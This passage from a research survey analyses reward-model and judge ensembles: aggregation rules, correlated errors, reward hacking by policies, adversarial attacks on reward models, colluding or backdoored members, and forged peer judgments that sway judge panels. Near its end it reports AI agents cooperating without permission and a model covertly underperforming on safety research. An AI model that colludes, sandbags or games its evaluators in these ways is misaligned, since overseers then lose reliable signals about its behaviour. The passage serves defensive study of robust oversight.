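Too much caution can lower gold reward, however. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a policy to do well under the worst plausible version of one reward model. Its gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary reinforcement learning. A less pessimistic objective, which minimizes regret (the shortfall from the best policy under the same plausible reward), reached 1.43. The experiment perturbed one model's scores instead of combining scores from several, so it is only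 indirect evidence about using the minimum of an ensemble.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared the three rules from the Coste study, each applied to four reward models, with a single reward model made by merging eight specialized copies of its internal layers. The merged model generally led to higher gold rewards than any of the ensembles, but its gold rewards still declined after peaking. On one helpfulness test, the three ensemble rules were between 54.6% and 55.0% accurate, while an ordinary single model was 44.6% accurate, which is worse than guessing. These results may therefore not carry over to stronger reward models.

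Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a model on medical questions with scores from two language-model judges. The model scored 0.296 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when trained with one judge alone and 0.338 with the other. Averaging the two judges' scores gave 0.307, worse than using the better judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. A version that also gave more weight to confident judges reached 0.364, but one of its two training judges also graded the benchmark, which may have inflated its score.

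Ignoring disputed responses would be risky with a hostile judge. The training algorithm compares each response's reward with its group's average, and this method replaces a disputed reward with that average, so the response doesn't affect the policy. Whenever the honest judge gave a harmful response a low score, a hostile judge could give it a high one, and the policy would not learn to avoid it.

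### Four evaluators and a collapse in accuracy

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without giving it the right answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator, after reading a solution, would say yes to the question "Is the answer correct?" With the model evaluating itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

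Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training as the ensemble's reward increased. The policy again learned to produce formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

This happened even though averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the ordinary average is 74.5%, but the average logarithm corresponds to only 31%. One very low probability therefore reduces a response's reward sharply. The rule offers no protection once the same empty argument raises every evaluator's probability.

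Showing a single evaluator a few correct answers worked better than adding three evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, and it declined only slightly with 1%.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes a related problem in which the rewards measure different things, such as correctness and an easier secondary goal. If the aggregation rule treats the rewards symmetrically and gives some credit for satisfying either one alone, the policy can drift toward the easier goal. The paper proposes anchoring training on one trusted reward. The result doesn't apply to taking the minimum of the rewards, because satisfying only one of two yes-or-no rewards then earns nothing.

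### Best-of-K audits

Afrin and Shihab tested rules for best-of-K selection on GSM8K, where the selected response can be checked against an exact answer. Five judges scored 32 candidates from a small language model for each of 120 test prompts. In the table, covariance weighting is the minimum-variance method described earlier, here without negative weights, and CARE is a published method meant to estimate and remove influences the judges share.

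| Rule | Correct answers selected | Equivalent number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% | 9 |
| CARE | 9.2% | 11 |
| Mean | 10.0% | 12 |
| Minimum | 10.8% | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 10.8% | 13 |

No rule differed reliably from the mean, and three rules beat it by only one prompt. The audit had little power to detect a difference, because only 44 of the 120 prompts had any correct candidate. It did not test the median, trimmed mean or Krum.

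Panels of five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, averaged over all possible panels (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

An earlier audit in the same paper used two response generators and four judges from three model families. Going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement of the selected response's quality by 33% and 46% for the two generators, but the loss in quality compared with the best candidate, as estimated by a separate reward model, fell by only 10% and 16%. Adding judges can therefore reduce overstatement much more than it improves selection. The four judges carried about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

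### Using disagreement to find errors

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses disagreement to repair a reward model before training a policy on it. The method, called Adv-RM, has four steps:

1. Train an attacking policy to find responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.
2. Keep the responses that the target scores above an average ordinary response and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
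3. Pair each one with an ordinary response, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data.
4. Retrain the reward model and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. Human evaluators confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100% of sampled cases for the 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for the 70-billion one and 79% for the 340-billion one. One model rewarded responses that merely repeated the prompt, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated text without punctuation. These attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models, so a median of several such models might well have given these responses low scores.

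A policy could improve for two to three times as many steps with a retrained reward model as with an ordinary one. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble's mean reward or that mean minus the standard deviation. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found similar benefits from combining adversarial training methods. The resulting policies drifted less from the original model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

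The Adv-RM experiments also help explain why penalizing disagreement has had mixed results. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacking policy's responses. A penalty for disagreement therefore mostly adds noise until the policy reaches unusual responses. Adv-RM cannot find an error that both reward models make, since it searches only for responses on which they differ.

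### Choice of members, choice of rule and colluders

When all the members are honest, the choice of members usually matters more than the choice of aggregation rule, though noisy labels are an exception. Using members with different pretraining helps, but evaluators from different developers can still share an exploitable error. The mean does well in these experiments partly because no member gives an extreme score, so the results don't make it a good choice when some members may be hostile.

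Some of the cautious rules would resist colluders better than these experiments reveal. Suppose the honest members of an ensemble all score a response 0 and f colluders all score it x, with x above zero. The mean minus the standard deviation is then

(x/n) × (f − √(f(n − f)))

which is positive only if f is greater than n − f. A colluding minority that exaggerates would thus lower the reward it wants to raise. In the Eisenstein study, this rule cost half a point on summaries and about two points on dialogue compared with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. Like the minimum, however, it gives every member a veto.

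Reinforcement learning can also turn a bounded error into a large change in behavior. Suppose two responses both have the five honest scores from the earlier example: 0.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.9. Two colluders stay within the honest range by giving the response they favor 3.9 and the other 0.2. Under the earlier formula for a drift penalty of strength λ, the favored response's odds rise by a factor of exp(lead/λ), where the lead is how far its aggregate score exceeds the other's.

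| Rule | Favored response's lead | Odds multiplied by, λ = 1 | Odds multiplied by, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.90 | 2.5 | 37 |
| Mean | 1.06 | 2.9 | 69 |
| Trimmed mean (t = 2) | 1.53 | 4.6 | 461 |
| Krum | 3.70 | 40 | 2.7 million |

The mean does better than the trimmed mean only because the colluders avoid extreme scores. The median does best, but when the penalty is weak, two colluders can still shift the odds from even to 37 to 1.

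Training may also increase the colluders' influence, because the lead under the median is proportional to the spread of the honest scores. If the variance among honest members grew 2.5 times, as it did when Coste and colleagues optimized the mean, the spread would grow by a factor of 1.6 and the lead would rise to 1.42. With λ = 0.25, the odds would then be about 300 to 1. Nobody appears to have measured whether the spread grows this much when a policy optimizes a median, with or without colluders.

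Ordinary training also might not expose a planted weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies against single judges to see which of the judges' errors the policies would exploit. Most of the policies started from a checkpoint prepared for the experiment. One without this preparation, trained against a judge that served as a positive control, produced only 5 responses of the relevant kind in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. A backdoor with a rare trigger could likewise go unnoticed throughout training. If the same ensemble later selected responses for users, anyone who knew the trigger could still put it in a prompt.

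## Measurements of existing models: shared errors, natural faults and signs of coordination

The number of adversaries an ensemble can tolerate in practice depends on how often its honest members are wrong about the same response. Several studies have measured this for language models, but few have for conventional reward models.

The largest measurement is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

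| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by random guessing. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if the two models had the same developer and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two average models from different developers give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, but two that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so about 74% of the time.

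This measure is of little direct use for an ensemble that chooses between two responses, because members that both err must pick the same wrong one. The important quantity there is how often members err at the same time. The measure does help explain why models err together. Random errors would be spread over all the wrong answers, so the concentration on one of them suggests shared misconceptions or an option that attracts most models.

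More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A few of the hardest questions were unfair, for example because they referred to a document the models did not have.

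Majority voting was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is too strong. Identifying the best model also requires an answer key, and relying on one model gives no protection if that model is adversarial.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine language models from seven developers, acting as judges, were wrong on the same items. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer.

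Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a list of zeros and ones and calculated the correlation for all 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The earlier example used a similar correlation of 0.4, and its median of nine failed on 7.1% of bad responses without any colluders.

The table compares the panel's majority vote with the best single judge and with a simulation in which the judges vote independently. Each simulated judge keeps its own error rate at each of three difficulty levels, which are based on how much the human annotators disagreed.

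| Data set | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best judge | Independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing a response) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

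In the main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, which implies that all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51 items. A system that abstains when members disagree would have accepted those 29 answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456.

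More complex aggregation methods recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried one that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone and another that weights judges by their accuracy on labeled items, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and simulated independent voting. Weights based on the correlations between judges, similar in principle to Afrin and Shihab's minimum-variance weights, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. A median or trimmed mean would not have helped on RewardBench, because both pick the majority's choice when an odd number of judges vote between two options.

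Three of the four data sets test language inference, and many of their items are ambiguous. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which annotators disagreed most. If 55 people chose one label and 45 another, nine judges that choose the minority label all count as wrong, perhaps unfairly. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and it had the fewest on RewardBench, where each pair has a definite answer. RewardBench is also the only one of the four whose task resembles that of a reward ensemble. Part of the correlation there may arise because all nine judges tended to favor whichever response came first.

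The simulation may also overstate what independence would achieve. It adjusts for items that people find difficult, but models may find other items difficult.

### Shared biases in reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five conventional reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer included such an admission, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The median of the five models' scores would therefore also favor overconfident answers.

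The models differed in their length bias. An older model favored long answers, while several newer ones favored short answers even when those answers were wrong. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they tried to remove the older bias. Opposite errors can cancel in an ensemble, but if most developers overcorrect in the same way, their models will share the new error. The sample is small, and three of the five models came from a single developer and had the same training procedure, so they are not independent.

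A reward model also inherits biases from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships.

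To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both bases on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and with a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even then.

The experiment shows that a reward model can acquire a consistent leaning that does not come from its preference data and that average accuracy would not reveal. In an ensemble with five Llama-based members and two Gemma-based ones, the median would tend to follow the leaning of the Llama-based majority. Neither leaning is wrong in itself, however, and one-word answers are an unusual test.

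Members that give numerical scores can share errors, just as members that vote do. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 models estimate quantities for 529 questions and measured the errors in powers of ten. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers with that correlation carried as much information as 1.65 independent ones. For 30 answers from one model, the figure was 1.10. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the typical error by 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question.

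Combining five different models of similar accuracy did only 6.6% better than averaging repeated answers from each one. None of the 4,928 combinations Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than the best model alone. These results may exaggerate the problem for reward ensembles, because most of the models were small and the true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. Scores from 0 to 4 leave less room for large shared errors.

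### Whether different model families help

Designers often choose members from different model families, hoping they will make different mistakes. The evidence suggests this helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured errors for 21 judge configurations used to check labels for online shopping data. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models decide whether claims were true. The table gives the average correlation between errors.

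| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | about 0.54 | about 0.43 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between families. Kohli's comparison is weak because only two of the 36 pairs came from the same family. The three most correlated pairs in the main test each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93, compared with the 2.09 expected from seven judges with the panel's average correlation. The best judges apparently tended to fail on the same items. Manrique and colleagues also found that models resembled others of similar ability more than others from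 the same developer.

*SynthAVE* reports the results most favorable to diversity. An unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.9 independent ones at a correlation of 0.53, and 2.9 at 0.34. The paper's panel had about 2.6 effective votes and was more accurate than every individual judge, whereas Kohli's panel did not beat its best judge on three of four data sets. Some of the configurations differed in their prompts, however, so part of the correlation within families may come from using the same model more than once.

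Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation may not make much difference. If two members err with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two members each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Giving up much accuracy to get a more diverse ensemble can therefore increase shared errors.

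In their main experiment, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activations rather than its written answers. With one type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so using different families did not reduce shared errors.

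These averages do not cover everything that matters for a reward ensemble. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles with separately pretrained members were more robust when a policy was trained against them, even though the members all still gave higher rewards to lists. Using several model families also confines the damage from a poisoned base model or a dishonest supplier to the members that come from it. This holds regardless of how honest errors are correlated.

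Models from the same family can also vote as a bloc without any coordination. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four model families compare responses written by the same four families, and no judge assessed its own output. A family's responses received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three. Changing the panel's composition changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a panel with all four families equally represented. Controlling for how predictable a judge found the text reduced the effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it.

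This favoritism matters most when an ensemble compares outputs from different models. In best-of-K selection, the candidates usually come from one model, so a judge from the same family would favor them all, though it could still prefer the most predictable one.

### Finding shared errors

Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all members make. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this limit by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must share an error. The test does not require knowing which claim is true.

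The check misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts are then as consistent as correct ones. On three of the data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, but the check could prove errors in only 2% to 11%.

A similar check for judges that compare two responses is to show them each pair in both orders. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order was reversed. If one response is better and two judges both choose whichever comes first, they make the same error when the worse response comes first. This check does not apply to conventional reward models, which score each response separately.

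Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activations to find false claims among those that both models accept. Given a random pair of one false and one true claim, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar data sets and 64% to 66% of the time on unfamiliar ones, where chance is 50%. A designer would so need labeled examples from the kind of task the ensemble will face. Activations from one model worked as well as those from both, and a probe trained only to recognize true claims did better, at 90% on familiar data.

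Giving the members reliable information worked best. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small judges from different developers factual claims in which a number or a name had been changed. The judges' errors had correlations of 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names. Compared with what independent errors would produce, all three judges accepted the same false claim 3.13 times as often for numbers and 18.13 times as often for names. When the judges also received a trusted reference text, they never unanimously accepted a false claim.

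The ratios of 3 and 18 need careful interpretation because they depend on how often each judge errs. For two judges with a correlation of 0.4, joint errors are 1.6 times as common as under independence if each errs 40% of the time, but 4.6 times as common if each errs 10% of the time. A more accurate panel can thus have a higher ratio and still make fewer joint errors. References also help only with questions for which a trusted text exists, which excludes much of what reward models judge, such as tone or the quality of advice.

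### Faults that occur without an attacker

Some members fail because the software cannot read their answers. A language-model judge replies in text, and a parser extracts the scores. If the reply is malformed or the judge refuses to answer, the system in *RoPoLL* records a zero. This happened on average in 0.59% of cases on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, which includes prompts in many languages.

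*RoPoLL* also reports a 33% failure rate on HelpSteer 3 for the smallest judge, which has 4 billion parameters. The individual rates it plots for 13 judges average 3.38% and none exceeds 16%, so the 33% probably comes from a different sample.

A median easily handles faults at the average rates. If each of three judges fails independently 3.38% of the time, two or more fail together on about 0.3% of items. Leaving out the missing score would be simpler still, since the system detects when the parser fails. If it records a zero instead, a good response looks bad on HelpSteer 2, where zero is the lowest possible score. On HelpSteer 3, zero means that two responses are equally good, so the failure looks like a real tie.

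These rates are far below the 30% and 40% at which *RoPoLL* found its largest advantages for robust aggregation. However, they count only unreadable replies and leave out readable scores that are badly wrong. Conventional reward models output a number directly, so they do not produce unreadable replies.

### When members see each other's judgments

The proofs about medians assume that an adversary can change only its own score. That assumption fails if members read each other's judgments before deciding, as they do in some panels.

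*Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) tested seven judges from different developers that compared two descriptions of an image or two answers about it. Before the final verdict, each judge received a statement about the image that supposedly came from another member. When the statement was a deliberate falsehood, judges abandoned 35.4% of their correct verdicts on one data set and 33.2% on another. When it was a genuine mistake by another member, they abandoned 23.6% and 12.5%. The forged statements were more concise and confident than the genuine mistakes, which may account for the difference. Telling a judge that a statement was its own instead of another member's made almost no difference.

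An attacker who controls the channel between members may therefore not need any colluding members. Suppose all seven judges initially prefer the right response, each sees a forged statement, and each independently has a 35.4% chance of changing its verdict. A majority would then be wrong about 21% of the time.

Shu's defense collects every member's judgment before showing it anything from the others, then discards any quoted statement that conflicts with the majority of those independent judgments. This blocked 84.9% of the forgeries but also rejected 4.9% of genuine correct statements. It reduced the net loss in accuracy from 20.3 percentage points to 0.5. The defense works only when the majority of independent judgments is right, so it would not help where members share an error.

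Discussion can also hide uncertainty without removing error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let models see each other's estimates and revise them over three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error common to all of a model's answers to a question barely changed. A designer who used disagreement as a warning sign would have lost most of that signal. It is safer for ensemble members to score responses before seeing each other's scores.

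### What is known about collusion and hidden bias

None of these studies documents collusion among reward models in actual use, but none looked for it, so this is weak evidence that it does not happen.

In a brief independent investigation in August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and cooperated without permission. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Neither case involved a reward ensemble, but they make it harder to dismiss coordination or concealed underperformance by AI models as purely hypothetical.

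Correlations like those above would be a poor way to find colluders. Suppose two members each err on 10% of responses, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. If they also agree to endorse the wrong choice on one response in a hundred, the correlation rises only to 0.45. In Kohli's main test, correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 with no sign of coordination, so this pair would not stand out.

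Measuring correlations separately for each topic would be more sensitive. If the one response in a hundred always concerned a particular company's products, two colluders would be wrong together on nearly every comparison in that category. But testers would have to think of checking that category and have reliable labels for it. Even a perfect correlation there could come from shared training data rather than collusion.
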